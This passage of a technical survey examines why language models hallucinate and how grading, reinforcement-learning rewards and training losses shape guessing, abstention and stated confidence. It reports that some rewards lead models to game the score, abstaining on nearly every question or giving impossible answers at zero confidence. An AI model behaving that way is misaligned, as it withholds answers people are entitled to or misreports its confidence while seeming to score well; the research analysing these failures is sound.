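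Both results depend heavily on the premise that facts are arbitrary. In its strict form, the premise is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true after training. This is reasonable for a stranger's date of birth but plainly wrong for sums, spelling or grammar, where most of what a good model writes is new and correct. Many real facts are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala give the example of somebody who eats the same lunch every day. A model that learns such habits may invent less. The theorems do not address how much of what users ask about is as arbitrary as a birthday, which is an empirical question.

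### Whether more data could make errors negligible

A separate line of theory uses computability to show that, for some assignments of correct answers, every language model must err on infinitely many inputs, however it was trained. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this result but argue that it doesn't matter in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, if the number i has probability (½)^i for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, all the numbers above 20 together have a probability of about one in a million.

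Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily small with enough correct training data. Their proof uses an algorithm called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer it has seen and returns an empty string for anything else. With enough data, it will have already stored nearly every question it is asked. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For questions of up to 20 characters over a 27-letter alphabet, their formula gives a requirement of more than 10³⁰ examples. They acknowledge that this is huge, and prove that no algorithm can do much better without assumptions about the structure of language.

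This reply refutes the computability argument, its target, but not the birthday argument. Suzuki and colleagues misread Kalai and Vempala's theorem when they set it aside as a case where the training data and the real world follow different distributions. Kalai and Vempala sample the training data from the true distribution. The two results are compatible, because when the data covers nearly every question, hardly any facts are missing and the lower bound on errors drops to almost zero. It is doubtful that real corpora are approaching that coverage, since Kalai and Vempala observe that in many natural collections a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, even as the collection grows.

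### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, since the model no longer has to match the frequencies in a corpus. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer with a chance k of being correct earns k points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever k is above zero. For example, guessing a person's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

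Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The exception, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. One example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

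How far grading causes errors in deployed models is harder to establish. In a plain-language summary published by OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but claim that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by evaluation scores. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning, where a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else favors guessing in the same way.

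### Charging for mistakes

The remedy they propose is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs L points. Answering then has an expected score of

k − L(1 − k)

which is above zero exactly when k > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L. This gives

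L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, a mistake loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure.) If a model is 80% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At 75%, the expected score is 0. The table gives the expected score for answering under several thresholds.

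| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question and doing so in existing benchmarks, since separate tests for hallucination attract little attention. When the penalty is unstated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on how large the penalty is. Stating it lets a single model do well at any penalty by changing how readily it answers.

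The *Nature* paper tests this on four frontier models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard, in which the model writes two answers and abstains if it judges them inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer judging models by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, though at zero it was modified so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

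The same experiment suggests that instructions alone may not be enough. The prompt explained the rule, but without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

Several groups have used the same scoring in reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake. It reports that hallucinations fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while a truthfulness score that subtracts mistakes from correct answers rose from 5.3% to 37.2%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for abstaining can considerably reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

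*TIAR* (2026) points out that a penalty of 1 fixes the threshold at one half. It instead varies the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question, from 1 when every attempt fails to 0 when half succeed. The break-even point is still one half, but abstaining on a question the model cannot answer now earns a clear reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does something similar for models that search the web. It measures how often the model answers each training question correctly and sets the reward for abstaining to one minus a scaled version of that rate, with a correction if the model starts to refuse too much or too little.

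That correction guards against a common failure, in which the model learns to abstain on nearly everything. *KARL* (2026) observes this failure with fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and traces it to the way training compares responses. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. On a hard question, the group often contains only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions are then above average, so GRPO makes them more probable even if the model could have found the answer with more attempts.

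Once the model always abstains, all the responses in a group earn the same reward, so the rewards provide no training signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) derives a collapse of this kind mathematically and calls it "the dynamical caveat" to the proposal of Kalai and colleagues. Training may therefore fail to produce the best behaviour even though the scoring rule gives that behaviour the highest score.

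### Training a model to state its confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried the stated-threshold rule directly. They drew t at random for each training question, put it in the prompt, and penalized a mistake by t/(1 − t). This did not work, because the trained model abstained about as often at every threshold. It abstained too much even at t = 0, where it should always have answered.

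They had more success by asking the model to write down its confidence s and leaving the decision to a simple rule outside the model, which withholds the answer if s is below the user's threshold. To obtain a reward for s, they averaged a rescaled version of the threshold score over all values of t from 0 to 1. The result is

reward = correct − (s − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. If the answer has a chance k of being right, the expected reward works out at 2sk − s². This is largest when s equals k, so honest confidence pays best, and it then equals k². Since k² rises with k, the model also gains by improving its answers.

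*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the same reward under the name RLCR, and shows that the choice of penalty matters. The logarithmic score also rewards calibrated confidence, but adding it to the correctness reward can make an answer that is certain to be wrong score higher than the model's best guess. If the best guess has a 30% chance of being right and the model states 30% confidence, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, or about −0.31. If the model gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0, the reward is 0. With the Brier score, the best guess has an expected reward of 0.09 and the wrong answer still gets 0. In a toy prediction task, the model trained with the logarithmic score soon gave an impossible answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which resulted in perfect calibration and an accuracy of 0. The model trained with the Brier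 score reached 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.02.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 0.5. Training with the Brier reward raised this figure from 0.715 to 0.902, while GPT-5 scored 0.706. The model trained with the Brier reward solved 39.5% of the problems, compared with 36.1% when trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

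The benefit carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, where the small model gets about 6% of questions right, the same figure rose from 0.561 to 0.704. The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.46. That is about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but worse than Grok-4's 0.31 and GPT-5's 0.10, although Wu and colleagues call it on par with frontier models including Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

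### Making the stated threshold work

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traces the failure of the direct approach to a step in GRPO that divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, and repairs the approach. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers and four abstentions. Each wrong answer earns −1 when t = 0.5 and −9 when t = 0.9, while each abstention earns 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the rewards are −1 and +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty is lost. Only groups that also contain a correct answer preserve some trace of it, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

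They therefore leave out the division. The large penalties at high thresholds are then no longer scaled down and can make training unstable. To prevent this, they multiply all the rewards for a given t by (1 − t)^b. This factor is positive, so it doesn't change when answering has a positive expected reward. They start with b = 0, which keeps the penalties large while the model learns to distinguish thresholds, and gradually raise it to 1, where the penalty for a mistake is at most one point.

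The resulting method, RLEC, produced a 4-billion-parameter model that responds to the target stated in the prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model abstained on more questions, from about 19% to 49% averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still short of the 90% target.

The table compares three ways of training a larger, 30-billion-parameter model. RLVR uses the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions falls below the target, averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9. A correct answer scores 1 − t, a mistake scores −t and abstaining scores 0.

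| Training | Accuracy when always answering | Shortfall, all questions | Score, all questions | Shortfall, SimpleQA-Verified | Score, SimpleQA-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 | 0.372 | −0.309 |
| RLCR (stated confidence) | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 | 0.367 | −0.311 |
| RLEC (stated target) | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 | 0.368 | −0.132 |

Across all questions, RLEC almost always meets the target and loses no accuracy when it has to answer, although at 4 billion parameters the comparison is less one-sided and RLCR has the better score. The pooled figures depend mostly on the larger benchmarks, and the last two columns are much less encouraging. SimpleQA-Verified tests obscure facts, the kind of question closest to the birthday theorem. RLEC loses fewer points there because it abstains more often. When it does answer, its shortfall of 0.368 corresponds to an accuracy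 of about 9%, hardly above the 8.3% it gets by answering everything, so it has barely learned which answers to withhold on these questions.

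## Losses that modify maximum likelihood

Scoring rules for abstention and confidence change how developers train a model after pretraining. An older line of work, mostly from 2016 to 2023, kept training on human text but changed the loss. Each of these losses discourages some kind of output based on a property that a program can measure without knowing whether the output is valid.

### Distance from a reference answer

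Log-loss treats all wrong outputs alike, whether a translation differs from the reference translation by one word or by all of them. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, replaced the single reference y* with a spread of targets:

t(y) = exp(r(y, y*)/τ) / Z

Here r is a reward for closeness to the reference y*, τ controls how widely the targets spread, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In the experiments, r was minus the number of edits needed to turn y into y*. If there were only three possible outputs, zero, one and two edits away from y*, τ = 1 would give them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training program draws a target from t and applies the ordinary log-loss to it.

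This minimises the forward divergence KL(t ‖ q), where q is the model. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output minimises the reverse divergence KL(q ‖ t), and both are lowest when q equals t. The forward version can train a model from random parameters, whereas reinforcement learning would have little reward to learn from because such a model almost never generates a high-reward sentence. Earlier attempts at reinforcement learning had all started from a model trained by maximum likelihood.

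On TIMIT, a test of transcribing speech sounds, the error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.9%. The best setting was τ = 0.9, at which nearly every training target contained deliberate mistakes. In English-to-French translation, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 36.5 to 36.9.

Edit distance suits speech sounds because a recording has essentially one correct transcription, but it is a poor guide to validity elsewhere. Changing a birth year from 1879 to 1897 takes one edit and makes the sentence false. A faithful rewording may share no words with the original, and *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) gives the example of "automobiles move quickly" and "cars are fast". The method also needs a reference answer for every input, which general text does not supply. Its main advantage over reinforcement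 learning shrank once developers had pretrained models that already answered correctly some of the time.

### Repetition

Language models of 2019 often got stuck in loops. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, show a model listing the languages in a song and then writing "Portuguese" dozens of times. The problem is worst under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Their remedy adds a penalty on a set C of unwanted tokens:

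loss = −log q(xₜ) − α Σ log(1 − q(c)), summed over the tokens c in C

The set of penalized tokens contains every token already in the context except the correct next one. A second version has the model write a continuation, then penalizes the tokens in any phrase the model repeats.

The experiments trained a 16-layer model on 100 million words of Wikipedia and measured the share of four-word sequences in its greedy continuations that were repeats. The share was 44.2% with ordinary training, 28.3% with the first penalty, and 5.8% with both penalties, compared with 0.6% in human text. The second penalty took only 1,500 extra updates. Perplexity, the exponential of the log-loss per token, rose slightly from 25.6 to 26.7.

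Crowdworkers preferred the new model to the old one in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at once. Against the old model with top-p sampling, they preferred the new model in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant, although a small group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time. For ordinary readers, changing the sampling method may have fixed much of the problem without retraining.

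Text that doesn't repeat itself can still be false. In one of the repaired continuations, a basketball player joins the 2012 All-NBA First Team in February, but the league announces that team after the regular season ends in spring. Repetition is also often correct. In human text, 49% of words have already appeared within the previous 128 words, and proofs and computer programs have to reuse names. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) later combined the penalty with reinforcement learning.

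### Being distinguishable from human text

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, replaces the fixed loss with a second network. This discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that a text x came from a person. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

E[log D(x)] over human texts + E[log(1 − D(x))] over generated texts

Unlike a model trained by maximum likelihood, the generator in a GAN learns from its own output. GANs worked well for images, where a generator can change a pixel slightly to improve the discriminator's score, but a word cannot be changed slightly. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) explains that developers therefore had to use noisy reinforcement-learning estimates of the gradient. Because of this, most began with maximum likelihood and added a little adversarial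 training, which did not improve results in evaluations.

ScratchGAN was trained without maximum likelihood. Its discriminator scored every word rather than only complete sentences, and large batches reduced the noise in training. On news sentences it reached a perplexity of 154, against 42 for maximum likelihood and 5,725 for a random model. It did about as well as maximum likelihood on several measures of quality and diversity, but some of those measures are weak. A simple model based on five-word sequences scored almost perfectly on one of them, even though its samples were very poor.

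Even an ideal text GAN would not solve the validity problem, because its optimum is the distribution of human text, including human mistakes. Maximum likelihood has the same optimum. In practice, a discriminator could not detect a false date in a well-written sentence unless it had learned the correct date. Text GANs did not replace maximum likelihood, but reward models trained on human preferences also use one network to score another's output.

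### Concentrating on probable text

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, blame the forward KL divergence for making a model cover every training text, including the bad ones. They start from a different measure:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

If the data p contains no errors, the model's error rate cannot exceed the total variation distance TV(p, q). A small distance therefore guarantees few errors, but a large distance does not imply many. In the earlier example with three valid strings, model A is at a distance of 0.10 and errs a tenth of the time, while model B is at 0.47 and never errs. Total variation therefore ranks A ahead of B, as log-loss does.

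Computing the distance requires the true probability of each text, which nobody knows. The practical approximation, TaiLr, multiplies each token's log-loss by a weight:

w = q / (γ + (1 − γ)q)

Here q is the model's probability for the token that actually came next, and γ = 0 gives ordinary log-loss. With γ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.91, and one with probability 0.01 gets 0.09. Surprising tokens therefore have little effect on training. The assumption is that many of these tokens are noise, such as a detail in a summary that the source article never mentioned.

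Ji and colleagues compared TaiLr with several other methods. D2GPo spreads the target probability over words with similar meanings, loss truncation discards the training examples with the highest loss, and GOLD adapts reinforcement learning to a fixed set of demonstrations. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary, and Mauve measures how closely a collection of generated stories resembles human ones. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

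| Training loss | Translation (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Stories (Mauve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 34.27 | 35.70 | 56.42 |
| Unlikelihood | 32.82 | 34.84 | 59.35 |
| D2GPo | 34.50 | 35.64 | 53.35 |
| Loss truncation | 34.48 | 35.85 | 45.35 |
| GOLD | 34.68 | 35.79 | 15.44 |
| TaiLr | 35.05 | 36.24 | 64.64 |

TaiLr ranks first on all three tasks, but it beats log-loss by less than one point on all except stories. The best γ for stories was about 0.00001, so a token's weight fell to half only when its probability was as low as one in 100,000. The weighting also cannot distinguish noise from rare truths, because a birthday that appears once in the corpus is as improbable to the model as a typing error. It also leaves a popular myth with nearly its full weight.

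For translation, it may be enough to produce the single best output. *Beyond MLE* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) considers losses of the form −E[f(q(x))], which is log-loss when f = log. The logarithm rises more slowly as q(x) increases, which discourages a model from putting all its probability on one text. The paper proves that if f is convex, meaning it rises at a constant or growing rate, the optimal model always produces the most common output in the data.

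With the simplest convex choice, f(q) = q, the objective is proportional to the validity rate if the data is spread evenly over the whole valid set. But real data is uneven. Suppose translators use each of three correct wordings 24% of the time and the same mistranslation 28% of the time. A model that matches the data is right 72% of the time, but a model that maximizes the convex objective always produces the most common output, which here is the mistranslation.

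Models also barely learn from convex losses, because the gradient is proportional to the probability of the entire sentence. For 20 tokens of probability 0.5 each, that probability is about one in a million. The paper therefore uses f = q^(k/T), where T is the sentence length and k is a constant. This sharpens the distribution without collapsing it. BLEU rose only from 27.6 to 27.8 for an ordinary English-to-German model with beam search. It rose from 11.2 to 20.5 for a model that produces all its tokens in parallel and so cannot represent the data distribution. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B with this loss instead of log-loss raised its average BLEU over four translation directions from 17.6 to 19.4.

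### Why pretraining kept the log-loss

None of these losses replaced log-loss in large-scale pretraining. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that "pre-training" still usually means minimising log-loss in next-token prediction.

Log-loss is a strictly proper score, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Unlikelihood training lacks this property. Suppose that only two tokens can come next, that they are equally likely, and that only the first has already appeared in the context. Log-loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of ½. With α = 1, the unlikelihood loss is lowest at ⅓ for the first token and ⅔ for the second, however much data the model is trained on. Sathe and Sarawagi observe that unlikelihood and contrastive losses are not statistically consistent in this sense and that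 large-scale pretraining has not adopted them. A distortion that helps with stories could harm a base model that must later write code.

Other strictly proper scores exist, including the Brier score, but computing them for whole texts means summing over every possible text. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) applies them one token at a time, so the sum covers only the vocabulary. The paper reports substantial improvements in translation and summarisation. With LLaMA models, the researchers changed the loss only during fine-tuning because pretraining was too expensive.

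The Brier score also has a weak gradient when the correct token's probability is low, which is where a strong gradient matters most early in training. If that probability is 0.001, the gradient on the token's logit has a magnitude of 0.999 under log-loss but less than 0.004 under the Brier score. Developers use alternatives to log-loss when they cannot compute a likelihood. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), whose models predict continuous vectors instead of tokens, uses another strictly proper score for this reason.

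Log-loss also takes little compute, because one pass over a text gives a training signal at every token and the model does not have to generate anything. Norouzi and colleagues estimate that methods which sample from the model can take twice as long to compute each gradient. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026), which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens as an unordered group, keeps a form of log-loss partly because it can reuse highly optimised code. Two other losses tested in the paper, hinge and binary cross-entropy, did worse than ordinary training.

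Changes that preserve consistency are more likely to work. Sathe and Sarawagi replace the single next-token target with a compact estimate of all the tokens that follow the same short context in the corpus. Their models reach the same perplexity in nearly half as many steps, but they also learn the errors in the corpus faster.

### Next-token prediction as reinforcement learning

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, return to the pretraining loss with a new purpose, which is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They show that log-loss is equivalent to a one-step reinforcement learning problem in which the correct next token earns a reward of 1/q and every other token earns 0. They then change the reward for the correct token to

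(1/q)^((1 − q)^β)

With β = 0, this is log-loss. A negative β increases the reward and concentrates probability on the correct token, while a positive β leaves the distribution flatter. The change is small. At β = −0.25, the reward for a token of probability 0.5 is 2.28 instead of 2, and no token's reward rises by more than about 14%. Two other variants leave this reward unchanged and penalize tokens outside the model's top 100 or reward wrong tokens within it.

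They pretrained models on 500 billion tokens, then on 100 billion more that included more reasoning text, and finally applied RLVR on mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after 1,000 RLVR steps. The two larger models use only 0.5 and 1 billion of their parameters for each token, which helps explain why the 10-billion model trails the smallest.

| Pretraining loss | 4 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |
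|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 20.49% | 14.37% | 34.79% |
| Larger reward (β = −0.25) | 21.34% | 16.18% | 36.06% |
| Smaller reward (β = 0.5) | 21.37% | 14.49% | 32.41% |
| Penalty outside the top 100 | 21.25% | 16.50% | 36.02% |
| Reward within the top 100 | 21.19% | 14.74% | 34.13% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a more concentrated distribution prepares a model better for reinforcement learning than a more varied one. Results for the two larger models support this, with gains of 1.2 to 2.1 points from the two losses that concentrate the distribution. Results for the smallest model don't, since all four changes help it about equally. The flatter distribution also does slightly better at 20 billion parameters when a model gets 64 attempts at each problem, solving 68.0% against 67.5% for β = −0.25. The tables give no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

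The experiment evaluates a pretraining loss by how well the model performs after later reinforcement learning, whereas the earlier papers evaluated the generated text. The reward still goes to whatever token the corpus contains, even when what the corpus says is false. In 2026, *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* moved further from log-loss. It has the model generate several tokens at uncertain points in a text and rewards the whole sequence, but that reward is also based on the original text.

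## Objectives built on a set of valid outputs

Every loss in the previous section compares a model with text that people wrote, so it can reward the model for reproducing common falsehoods. Two theoretical proposals build correctness into the objective. Hanneke and colleagues let the training algorithm check whether any given output is invalid. Joshi and colleagues give the algorithm only correct answers, but assume that the rule separating right answers from wrong ones is simple. Neither group tests its proposal on a language model. Their theorems identify when maximizing likelihood leads to valid output and when it doesn't.

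### Likelihood under a validity constraint

Hanneke and colleagues start with models that cannot match the data exactly. They imagine a corpus of poems by four-year-olds and articles from the *Annals of Mathematics*. A model may learn to imitate the style of the articles long before it can write a correct proof. If false proofs were heavily penalized, the model would do better to write only poems. But the corpus contains no examples of false proofs, so the learner cannot determine that the model's proofs are false.

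The learner therefore has two sources of information. It can draw texts from the true distribution p, all of them valid, and it can make validity queries. Each query submits a string to an oracle, which returns a verdict of valid or invalid. For LaTeX formulas, the oracle could be the compiler. The learner starts from a class Q of candidate models and aims to

minimise E[min(M, log 1/q(x))] over models q in Q, subject to q(V) = 1

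where the average is over texts x drawn from p. The cap M limits the cost of missing a text. Without it, missing even one would make the loss infinite, so a model could never give up on an outlier, or on a kind of text that it cannot write properly. A capped loss is also easier to estimate from a sample. Since no number of sampled checks can prove that a model is perfectly valid, the learner only has to come within ε₁ of the loss of the best fully valid model in Q and keep its rate of invalid output at or below ε₂.

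### The interval example

Hanneke and colleagues illustrate the problem with data spread over a region that no rectangle fits. The problem also arises in one dimension. Suppose the valid numbers are 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, the data contains each of them equally often, and every model in the class is uniform over an interval of whole numbers. The table uses a cap of M = 5.

| Model | Validity rate | Share of data covered | Log-loss | Capped loss |
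|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 50% | 100% | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1 to 4 | 75% | 60% | infinite | 2.83 |
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 60% | infinite | 2.66 |
| 9 to 10 | 100% | 40% | infinite | 3.28 |
| 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 (not an interval) | 100% | 100% | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Maximum likelihood selects the interval from 1 to 10, because every other interval misses part of the data and so has infinite log-loss. Half of the output from this interval is invalid, so the validity constraint rules it out. The best remaining interval is 1 to 3, which produces only valid output but covers just 60% of the data.

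The cap alone does not solve the problem, because only the queries can distinguish invalid numbers from valid numbers that happen not to occur in the data. With M = 3, the capped loss of the interval 1 to 3 falls to 1.86, so this interval beats 1 to 10 even without the constraint. But its capped loss on the same data would also be 1.86 if 4 to 8 were valid.

The last row of the table shows how much the answer depends on the model class. There would be no conflict if the class included a model that could represent two separate runs of numbers. Hanneke and colleagues seek a guarantee relative to the best valid model in the class, and in this example that model never produces 9 or 10.

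### Why a learner confined to the class can need too many queries

With so few intervals, a learner can try them all. For larger classes, Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner that must return a model from the class can need exponentially many queries, even with unlimited data and computing time.

Their simplest illustration is a search for a needle in a haystack. Every data point is the number 0. Each model in the class outputs 0 half the time and some other number i half the time, with a different i for each model. Only one of these other numbers is valid, and the data doesn't show which. With a million candidates, a learner that must choose a model from the class would need about half a million queries on average to find the valid one. If the learner could use a model outside the class, it could always output 0, which is valid and fits the data better.

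The formal proof uses strings of d features that are each on or off. Every training string has exactly one feature on, and these d strings are equally common. Each model in the class has a set of allowed features. It turns each allowed feature on independently with probability 1/2 and leaves the rest off. A string is valid if fewer than d/6 of its features are on, or if all the features that are on belong to a hidden list of d/3 features. The best valid model allows exactly the features on the hidden list.

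To match its coverage, a learner has to allow at least d/3 features, and if any of them is not on the list, more than a quarter of the output is invalid. Training strings have only one feature on, so they give no information about the list. A query is informative only if it has between d/6 and d/3 features on, and each "invalid" answer eliminates at most one of e^(d/216) candidate lists. For 10,000 features, there are about 10²⁰ candidates.

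### Filtering one model with later ones

Hanneke and colleagues escape this lower bound with an algorithm that may return a distribution from outside the class:

1. Draw a fixed set of texts from p.
2. Consider only the models that give zero probability to every output already known to be invalid, and find the one with the lowest capped loss on the texts.
3. Sample outputs from this model and query each of them. If all are valid, return the model and stop.
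4. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list of known ones and go back to step 2, for up to R rounds.
5. If no model has passed after R rounds, pick one of the R models at random. To generate, sample an output from it, and keep the output only if some model from a later round also gives it positive probability. If none does, output a fixed valid text instead.

In the interval example, the first model is 1 to 10. Even if the queries turn up only one invalid number, such as 5, the interval 1 to 3 has the lowest capped loss among those that avoid it, and it passes. The haystack example needs the filter in step 5. In each round, the algorithm tries a new number i, finds it invalid and moves on. After R rounds, the only output that models from different rounds share is 0, so only 0 passes the filter.

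The filter removes invalid outputs because later models had to avoid everything already known to be invalid. Suppose the model from round i and another model q both produce a set of invalid outputs that makes up at least ε₂/R of model i's output. The queries in round i would almost certainly have found one of these outputs, which would have prevented any later round from choosing q. Each later model therefore lets through invalid outputs that make up less than ε₂/R of model i's output, and together they let through less than ε₂.

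The filter also removes some valid text, but not much. It blocks a text covered by the chosen model only if no later model covers it, which can happen in only one round for any given text. Since the learner picks one of the R rounds at random, the filter removes at most 1/R of the data on average. Each removed text adds at most M to the loss, so a number of rounds proportional to M/ε₁ keeps the total increase within ε₁.

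Apart from a constant factor, the algorithm needs

M² log |Q| / ε₁² texts and M² log |Q| / (ε₁² ε₂) validity queries

where |Q| is the number of models in the class. The logarithm is what makes the bound polynomial, because log |Q| grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The bound is still enormous for a language model. A billion parameters of 16 bits each make log |Q| about 11 billion, so with M = 10, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01 the formula comes to about 10¹⁶ queries.

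Hanneke and colleagues also study the looser goal of competing with the best model whose rate of invalid output is at most some tolerance α. This version can use graded validity scores and lets the model replace a doubtful text with a dummy symbol, much like saying "I don't know". The number of queries grows with the cube of M/(ε₁ε₂) and the square of log |Q|, and the algorithm must track every model in the class. They left open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

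### When plain likelihood is enough

The lower bound depends on a class whose models put much of their probability on outputs that never appear in the data. In *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) study the opposite case and prove that maximum likelihood yields valid output without any queries when the class contains the true distribution p.

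Suppose the true distribution p produces only valid strings, and a model q puts a share ε of its probability on invalid ones. For a text x drawn from p, the average of the ratio q(x)/p(x) is the total probability that q assigns to texts p can produce, which is at most 1 − ε. For n independent texts, the average of the product of these ratios is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance that q fits the sample as well as p does is also at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a million candidate models and ε = 1%, about 1,840 texts leave at most a 1% chance that any model with at least that share of invalid output fits as well as p.

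The bound that Rittler and Chaudhuri prove has the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood model has at most ε₂ of invalid output and is within a total variation distance of ε₁ from p, provided that the number of texts is at least a constant times

(log |Q| + log 1/δ) / min(ε₁², ε₂)

A cruder proof would require the model's whole distribution to be within ε₂ of p, which takes on the order of 1/ε₂² texts. Fewer texts are enough because a model that puts probability on strings absent from the data has less left for the strings in it. Some dependence on 1/ε₂ is unavoidable, because for any learner that returns a model from the class, there is a case in which, after 1/(8ε₂) texts, it still has at least a one in four chance of returning a model that produces too much invalid output.

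In the interval example, adding the uniform distribution over 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 to the class is enough to change which model maximum likelihood selects. It selects the new model because that model gives each training number a probability of 1/5 instead of 1/10.

Rittler and Chaudhuri suggest that their assumption is closer to current practice, because modern model classes are rich. But a class rich enough to contain the truth is also large, and the required sample grows with log |Q|. A class that allows every assignment of birthdays to a million people contains 365^1,000,000 models, so log |Q| is about 5.9 million. For ε₂ = 1%, the formula gives a required sample of about 590 million examples, or 590 per person. A corpus that size would contain hardly any facts that appear only once, so the guarantee does not conflict with the Is-It-Valid bound on errors.

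The guarantee also requires error-free data. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that if a reference distribution contains invalid outputs, a model that stays close to it in KL divergence must assign them some probability.

When the class does not contain the truth, a learner can still use fewer queries if the validity rule is simple. Rittler and Chaudhuri analyse a natural procedure for doing this. The learner fits a model in the ordinary way, queries a sample of its outputs, and trains a classifier on the query results together with the original data. It then discards whatever the classifier rejects and rescales the remaining probabilities. Applied to the interval 1 to 10, a correct classifier leaves the five valid numbers with a probability of 20% each, which is a better result than any interval gives.

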